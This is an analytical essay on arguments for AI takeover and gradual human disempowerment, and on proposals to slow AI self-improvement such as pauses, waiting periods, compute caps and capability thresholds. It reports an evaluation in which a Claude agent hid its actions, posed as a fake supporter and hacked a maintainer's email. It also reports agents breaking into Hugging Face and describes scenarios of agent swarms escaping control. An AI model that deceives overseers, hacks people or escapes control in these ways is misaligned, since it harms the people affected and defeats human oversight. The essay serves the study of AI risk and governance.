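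Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grows tenfold while workers' share of income falls from 60 per cent to 6, workers earn as much as before, but firms have little reason to care what they want. This relative disempowerment could look like prosperity. If AI businesses also bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, the same wages no longer pay for food and heating, and the disempowerment becomes absolute.

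Culture depends on people to write the songs, report the news and keep each other company. An idea that ruined everybody who held it would have nobody left to spread it. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and also keep them company, ideas can spread because they hold attention or suit whoever runs the systems. People might still enjoy the result, but they would have less say in what their society values.

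States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, just as some oil-rich governments have taxed their citizens little and given them little say. Elections might continue, but automation would make it easier for a government to ignore the results, because it would weaken the threat of strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient officials.

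When people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, their losses in the other two become harder to repair. For example, voters might respond to unemployment by demanding a tax on AI companies to fund an income for everyone. If those companies supplied most of the state's revenue, ministers would listen to them, and the companies' systems might also write much of the news that voters read about the tax. If the tax failed, the companies would have more money for the next campaign, and voters without jobs could not strike. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, or culture to protect the state, but this only works while at least one of the three still depends on them.

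The argument is most convincing about workers, who would clearly lose bargaining power if nobody needed their work. It is less convincing about humans losing control altogether, because people would still own the companies. If the owners kept making the important decisions, humans would still be in control, though very few of them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that owners face the same competition as everyone else, and that those who refuse to delegate will lose out to those who delegate. This may be true of daily business decisions, but it is harder to see why an owner would have to give up the right to remove the system that makes them.

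*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because chip factories and data centres need investors, electricity and a reasonably stable society. A severe economic crisis caused by automation might cut off the money for further automation. The objection is weaker against relative disempowerment, in which the economy booms throughout.

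### Thorstad's three hurdles

Thorstad welcomes arguments that don't rely on the singularity hypothesis, because he thinks the hypothesis is improbable. But he points out that anyone who gives it up must do more to show that an AI system could dominate the world, that it could cause an existential catastrophe, and that people need to act now.

On domination, he notes that slower progress gives rivals time to compete and people time to learn. The usual reply is that a takeover does not require a single dominant system. Carlsmith considers the combined power-seeking of many systems, and the argument by Kulveit and colleagues does not require coordination. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario of Christiano's in which a swarm of agents gains control of the company that made it, escapes, and spreads as billions of copies. Copies have already cooperated in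 practice. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had organised themselves through a makeshift message board.

AI systems might also gain control without outnumbering or outfighting everyone. Gibbs reports Christiano's view that they could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the systems down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its power.

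These replies remove the need for a singleton, but they assume that the AI systems would cooperate better than their human opponents, who would have AI systems of their own. Nobody has shown that the AI systems would cooperate this well. Copies of one model may share the same flaws and so fail together, but a rival company's model might report them.

Thorstad's doubts about catastrophe are harder to answer. Carlsmith replaced Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, raising money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad objects that even using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so causing financial disasters or manipulating people would certainly not be enough.

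AI agents already have some of the ordinary abilities that could lead to a loss of control. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a case from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent tried to hide what it had done, created a second identity that posed as a user of the product and supported its request, and hacked the maintainer's email. It combined hacking with social pressure, though it had not been told to deceive anyone. But it faced only a few people maintaining a piece of software, and overpowering a state would be far harder.

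Thorstad's example of nuclear weapons is about destruction, but humans could lose control without being destroyed, just as a country can lose its independence with most of its people still alive. An AI system could also get its power from people instead of from its own cleverness. Luuk separates an agent's impact into what it can discover, what it can do with existing know-how, and what its permissions allow it to do directly. Given such permissions, a simple program can flood a valley by opening the gates of a dam. One commenter on *What failure looks like* adds that by the time of Christiano's scenario any army worth having would be robotic, so people would face a military force they could not defeat.

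The best answer to the worry about loss of control, at least for now, is that armies, police forces and power companies still depend on people in December 2026 and can keep it that way. In Luuk's simulations of purely digital research, a superintelligent agent worked 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed authorisation, because waiting takes up a larger share of a fast agent's time. Without an explosion, AI could cause a catastrophe only if people first gave it a great deal of authority. Thorstad is right that Carlsmith did not show in detail how they would, but Kulveit and colleagues at least offer a reason why they might.

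His point about urgency has held up worst. He argued that safety research done at the time might be useless for AI in the distant future, just as research on the rule-based systems of the 1980s would be useless for modern neural networks. He also argued that later generations would be richer and better informed. This was a reasonable reply to an argument about 2070, but AI systems that deceive their overseers now exist, and researchers can study them directly.

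Forecasters who doubt an explosion have also moved closer to those who expect one. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a debate in which Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that society needs a plan in either case.

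Gradual disempowerment is urgent for a different reason, which does not depend on anyone's forecast of when AI will reach a given level. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over. If students stop training as accountants because they expect AI to do the work, firms will soon have to use AI whether or not it is ready. A government that later wanted human accountants back would have to wait years while new ones trained.

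### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of this picture. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. It distinguishes between inventing new methods, building useful products, and adopting those products. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes can do serious harm, such as in hospitals and courts.

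They also expect people to stay in charge. An unreliable system would fail in minor uses before anyone trusted it with major ones, and people would spend more and more of their work directing and checking AI. They argue that intelligence alone does not give a machine power over people. This is close to Luuk's position and fits the evidence on Thorstad's question about catastrophe rather well.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will change within months, but it doesn't rule out the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could take decades. When human oversight is expensive, Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers, courts and regulators to punish firms that remove it, while Kulveit and colleagues think firms that keep it will lose out to competitors. Both happen today. Airlines still employ two pilots for a plane that can largely fly itself, while few banks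 have a person approve each card payment.

The comparison with electricity is weakest inside the AI companies, which don't have to wait for hospitals or courts before they use AI to do AI research. In 2026 Anthropic took only five months to hand about a quarter of its research and development to lightly supervised AI. A technology can therefore spread slowly through society while its makers adopt it in months. Late in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out their common ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they disagreed about whether it would arrive soon.

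In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), a harsher sceptic, calls the existential-risk story a distraction from surveillance and concentrated economic power. He based this on finding no sign of self-sustaining improvement or acceleration. Part of that evidence is now out of date, since METR found a year later that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. One of his charts shows yearly gains on a popular knowledge test falling from 16.1 points to 3.6, but gains on any test have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent. He also criticises the chain of reasoning from Good to Bostrom. Gradual disempowerment begins with lost jobs and power in the hands of a few companies, dangers he considers well documented.

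### The premises of Christiano's 2026 warning

In November 2026 Christiano, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth as people are now, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

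Christiano's estimates of the risk rose quickly. In September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put it at 4 per cent for the next year and 15 per cent for the next three, and warned that the numbers did not come from a precise model. Two months later he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano pointed to METR's findings and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

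His September statement sets out the reasoning behind the warning:

1. AI may soon be able to do all AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this could happen within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
2. The resulting feedback loop may be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and the shortage of computing power.
3. Within six months of full automation, algorithms could then improve more than they have in the past decade, which he believes would produce superintelligence.
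4. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and this may give the agents reasons to seek power and hide their tracks.
5. Without much more reliable alignment, people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence.

The first three steps describe an intelligence explosion, so Paul Christiano, who wrote the best-known account of slow failure, now relies on one for his most urgent warning. He calls the evidence for the feedback loop "very uncertain". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

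The fourth step doesn't require an intelligence explosion. It is the old worry about measurable targets and influence-seeking, applied to the way companies train agents today. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. According to Field, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton now regard this method as a temporary fix, because it rewards a system for scoring well but doesn't teach it to want to help.

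Christiano's figures also imply that he is quite pessimistic about alignment. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates that if nobody slows down, there is roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a takeover risk of significantly more than 10 per cent. If all of that risk comes from superintelligence, he must think that one built so soon would have a well over 30 per cent chance of taking over. Patel adds that Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

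Someone who doubts the feedback loop can therefore reject the three-year date without rejecting the danger. If full automation only tripled the pace of research, and the pace then stayed constant, the decade of progress that Christiano expects within six months would take a little over three years. Companies would still have to find and correct bad training, though they would have more time to do it.

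The arguments depend on an explosion to very different degrees:

| Argument | Does it need an explosion? | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| One superintelligence quickly dominates the world | Yes | – |
| Slow failure through bad targets and influence-seeking | No, but fast progress makes it worse | Heavy reliance on AI systems that people can no longer understand or replace |
| Power-seeking AI | No | Strong incentives to deploy capable systems with flawed goals, and failure to correct them |
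| Gradual disempowerment | No | AI that replaces people in most roles, and competition that punishes those who keep people involved |
| Takeover within three years | Yes, for the date | On a longer timescale, training that still produces power-seeking |

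## Whether people could slow or stop the process

Christiano's warning of a takeover within three years assumes that companies keep developing AI as fast as they can. Vinge thought they would have little choice. In 1993 he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a strong economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning the advance by law only ensures someone else will get it first.

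But Vinge also allowed people some freedom to set the initial conditions. He compared the process to an avalanche, which a small push can set off, and admitted that the right push might not be clear. The starting date is itself an initial condition. If an intelligence explosion starts two years later, researchers have two more years to learn how to make AI systems accept correction. Delay could therefore be worthwhile even if Vinge was right that nobody can prevent the singularity.

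### When a pause would hold

Vinge's argument depends on incentives like those in the following example. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. Each scores 10 points if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it scores 12 and the other scores nothing. Racing is the better choice whatever the other company does, so both race and score 4 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI companies.

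Now suppose that racing alone scores only 8, because the winner might lose control of what it has built. Each company then prefers to slow down if the other does, and should slow down if it thinks the chance of the other doing so is more than two thirds. Good evidence that the rival has slowed down is enough for a pause in this case, whereas the prisoner's dilemma requires penalties for racing.

Some people at the companies talk as if they were in the second situation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In July 2026 employees of several AI companies signed a letter asking governments to help develop the tools for pacing AI. OpenAI's response, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future". Such statements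 are easy to make. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

A company that pauses alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead. If it is three months ahead and stops for a year, its rival catches up after three months and carries on. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

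A lone pause achieves more if rivals copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top" that relies on such copying. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and writes that after a few do so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

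A country pausing alone would also be limited by its lead over rivals, though that lead is longer than a single company's. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The companies would also need their government's help to coordinate a pause. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between them are "legally challenging". He also wants to keep American export controls, which could lengthen the lead by denying China advanced chips.

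Whether 6 to 12 months would be enough depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Lifland (2026) describes the project's preferred plan in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

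Anthropic said a pause by everyone would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part and had a credible way to show that they had slowed down. It offered the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites, but the United States left the treaty in 2019. So rivals can stop a race when each can check on the other, although the agreement may not last. Checking is harder with AI than with missiles, which can be counted, because inspectors can't tell from outside a data centre whether it is answering customers' questions or training a successor model.

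Vinge's argument is strong against a long pause by one company, and fairly strong against one by a single country. It is weaker against a joint pause, where it shows only that good intentions are not enough. Each side also needs evidence of what the others are doing, or a penalty that makes racing unattractive.

### Anthropic's delay and its modelled effect

Companies have already slowed down voluntarily, but only briefly. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic temporarily changed its pace in the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

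On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" in such a close race.

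Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much time such measures would gain. These estimates are very uncertain. The table also includes a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, which *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes.

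| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining one model six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | about a year until an intelligence explosion |

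The six-week delay gains so little because it postpones a training run but not the research. Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods, with the help of the models they already have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find in the meantime. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. If that model would have made research 6 per cent faster, its absence for 42 days costs about two and a half days of work. (Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the delay.)

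A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This may matter more than a late training run because, unlike the delay, it takes labour out of the loop.

The 14-day wait gains more time than the six-week delay because it applies to every generation of models. If six more generations separated today's models from superintelligence, and each wait stopped research completely, the waits would add 84 days. But research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly behind, so the waits would add less than that. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

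One advantage of a fixed wait is that it slows a fast loop more than a slow one. A 14-day wait adds about 12 per cent to a four-month generation but doubles a two-week one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) instead compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. On the modelled figures, Häggström is right that 14 days falls far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The experiment might still show whether a company can keep to such a rule when it has a better model available and a deadline to meet.

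### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page voluntary pledge and "Super Intelligence" as Trump's new name for AI in general, not just for machines far beyond human ability. The companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

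The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so it puts no binding limit on self-improvement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's promises about controls, audits and boards cover how carefully companies work but not how fast, so a company could keep them all while handing its research over to AI as quickly as it liked.

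Outside audits could still help with a later slowdown, because a pause will hold only if somebody can check it. Amodei welcomed the accord for promoting something like his proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. He now wants laws that require such evaluators and let the government block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

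### Ways to slow the loop

A *cap on computing power* limits how many AI researchers a company can run and how many experiments they can do. In Ord's version of Jones's model, the speed of progress is proportional to C^λ, where C is the computing power used for self-improvement. C affects the pace of growth but not the growth exponent. If λ is 0.6 and a company cuts C to a quarter of its previous level, progress slows to about 44 per cent of its previous speed. This would delay an explosion expected in two years to about four and a half years, but would not prevent it.

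Larsen and Dean's proposal would make a cut of about this size. Their example company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and only 4 per cent for other research, such as safety. The company would move most of the computing power to serving customers and to safety work. It would regularly report these shares, and an independent auditor would verify them. Larsen and Dean don't expect the resulting year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable.

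Jafari and colleagues go further and offer mathematical guarantees. They treat caps on electricity, limits on data throughput and compulsory evaluations as controls that can keep growth below the threshold for a finite-time singularity. This guarantee offers limited protection, because a system's capability could double every week without crossing that threshold. Their framework also includes controls that hold capability under a chosen ceiling. These would give real protection if regulators could measure capability and knew where to set the ceiling.

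A *monthly limit on capability gains* also faces a measurement problem. A limit of 5 per cent a month would turn any explosion into steady exponential growth of about 80 per cent a year, but it would need a scale for measuring capability. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested basing limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He considers perplexity an excellent research tool but warns that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

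Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would fail to predict any word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be very high, and it could stay within the limit despite its capability.

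Pachocki's own idea was a *pause at a set threshold*. Companies would agree not to cross a given level until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The pause would last until the safety work was done, rather than for a fixed time. But it would give companies a reason to declare the work finished, or to insist that they hadn't reached the threshold. Anthropic and METR could already disagree over whether progress had sped up by a factor of two or slightly less.

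*Human approval between generations* targets the handover from one AI system to the next, when a flawed system could pass on its flaws. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a scheme in which a developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, so that it cannot later swap in another. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the developer may use that version only for safety tests. Training can continue during the wait because, if it had to stop, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate, allowing a sudden leap when training resumed. For the wait to serve as human approval, somebody would also need the power to refuse the new version and enough understanding of the model to know when to do so.

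Ord also suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. Reporting wouldn't slow the process by itself, but it would take little effort and would show whether the loop was getting shorter, which a singularity requires. It would also help regulators decide how long a wait should be.

### Ord's warning about thresholds

A regulator might hope to measure whether an explosion is under way and intervene only if it is. Jafari and colleagues propose this use for their runaway test, which estimates the growth exponent. Operators would certify the system as safe while it passes the test, and shut it down automatically if it crosses a threshold.

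Ord argues that measurements over a limited stretch of growth cannot settle the matter unless one already knows what form the growth will take. Suppose capability starts at 1, k is 1 a year and the growth exponent is 0.9. After two years and seven months, capability has reached 10, and every test has found an exponent safely below 1. If the AI systems then discover a new approach that raises the exponent to 2, capability in the equation becomes infinite about five weeks later. The opposite mistake is just as easy. An exponent of 1.2 may fall to 0.8 before anything dramatic happens, and a regulator who had already shut the system down would have stopped a loop that was about to slow by itself.

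Even without such a change, measurements of AI capability are too rough to show whether an exponent close to 1 is above or below it. A rule that allowed an exponent of 0.99 and banned 1.01 would in practice depend on measurement error.

This is a serious problem for rules that require a forecast, but much less of one for rules about what is happening now. A speed limit doesn't depend on predicting which cars will crash. Regulators can likewise limit how much computing power goes into self-improvement, or how soon a new model may work on its successor, without knowing whether an explosion would have followed. Such rules would also cover a research programme that was ten times as fast as today's but no longer accelerating, which a test for an explosion would classify as safe.

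A law requiring each generation to take at least 60 days would also rule out a finite-time singularity, just as a physical minimum would, as long as the law covered every way of improving the system and every company obeyed it. It would not limit the size of each improvement, so regulators would still need another way to stop a single generation from being too capable to control.
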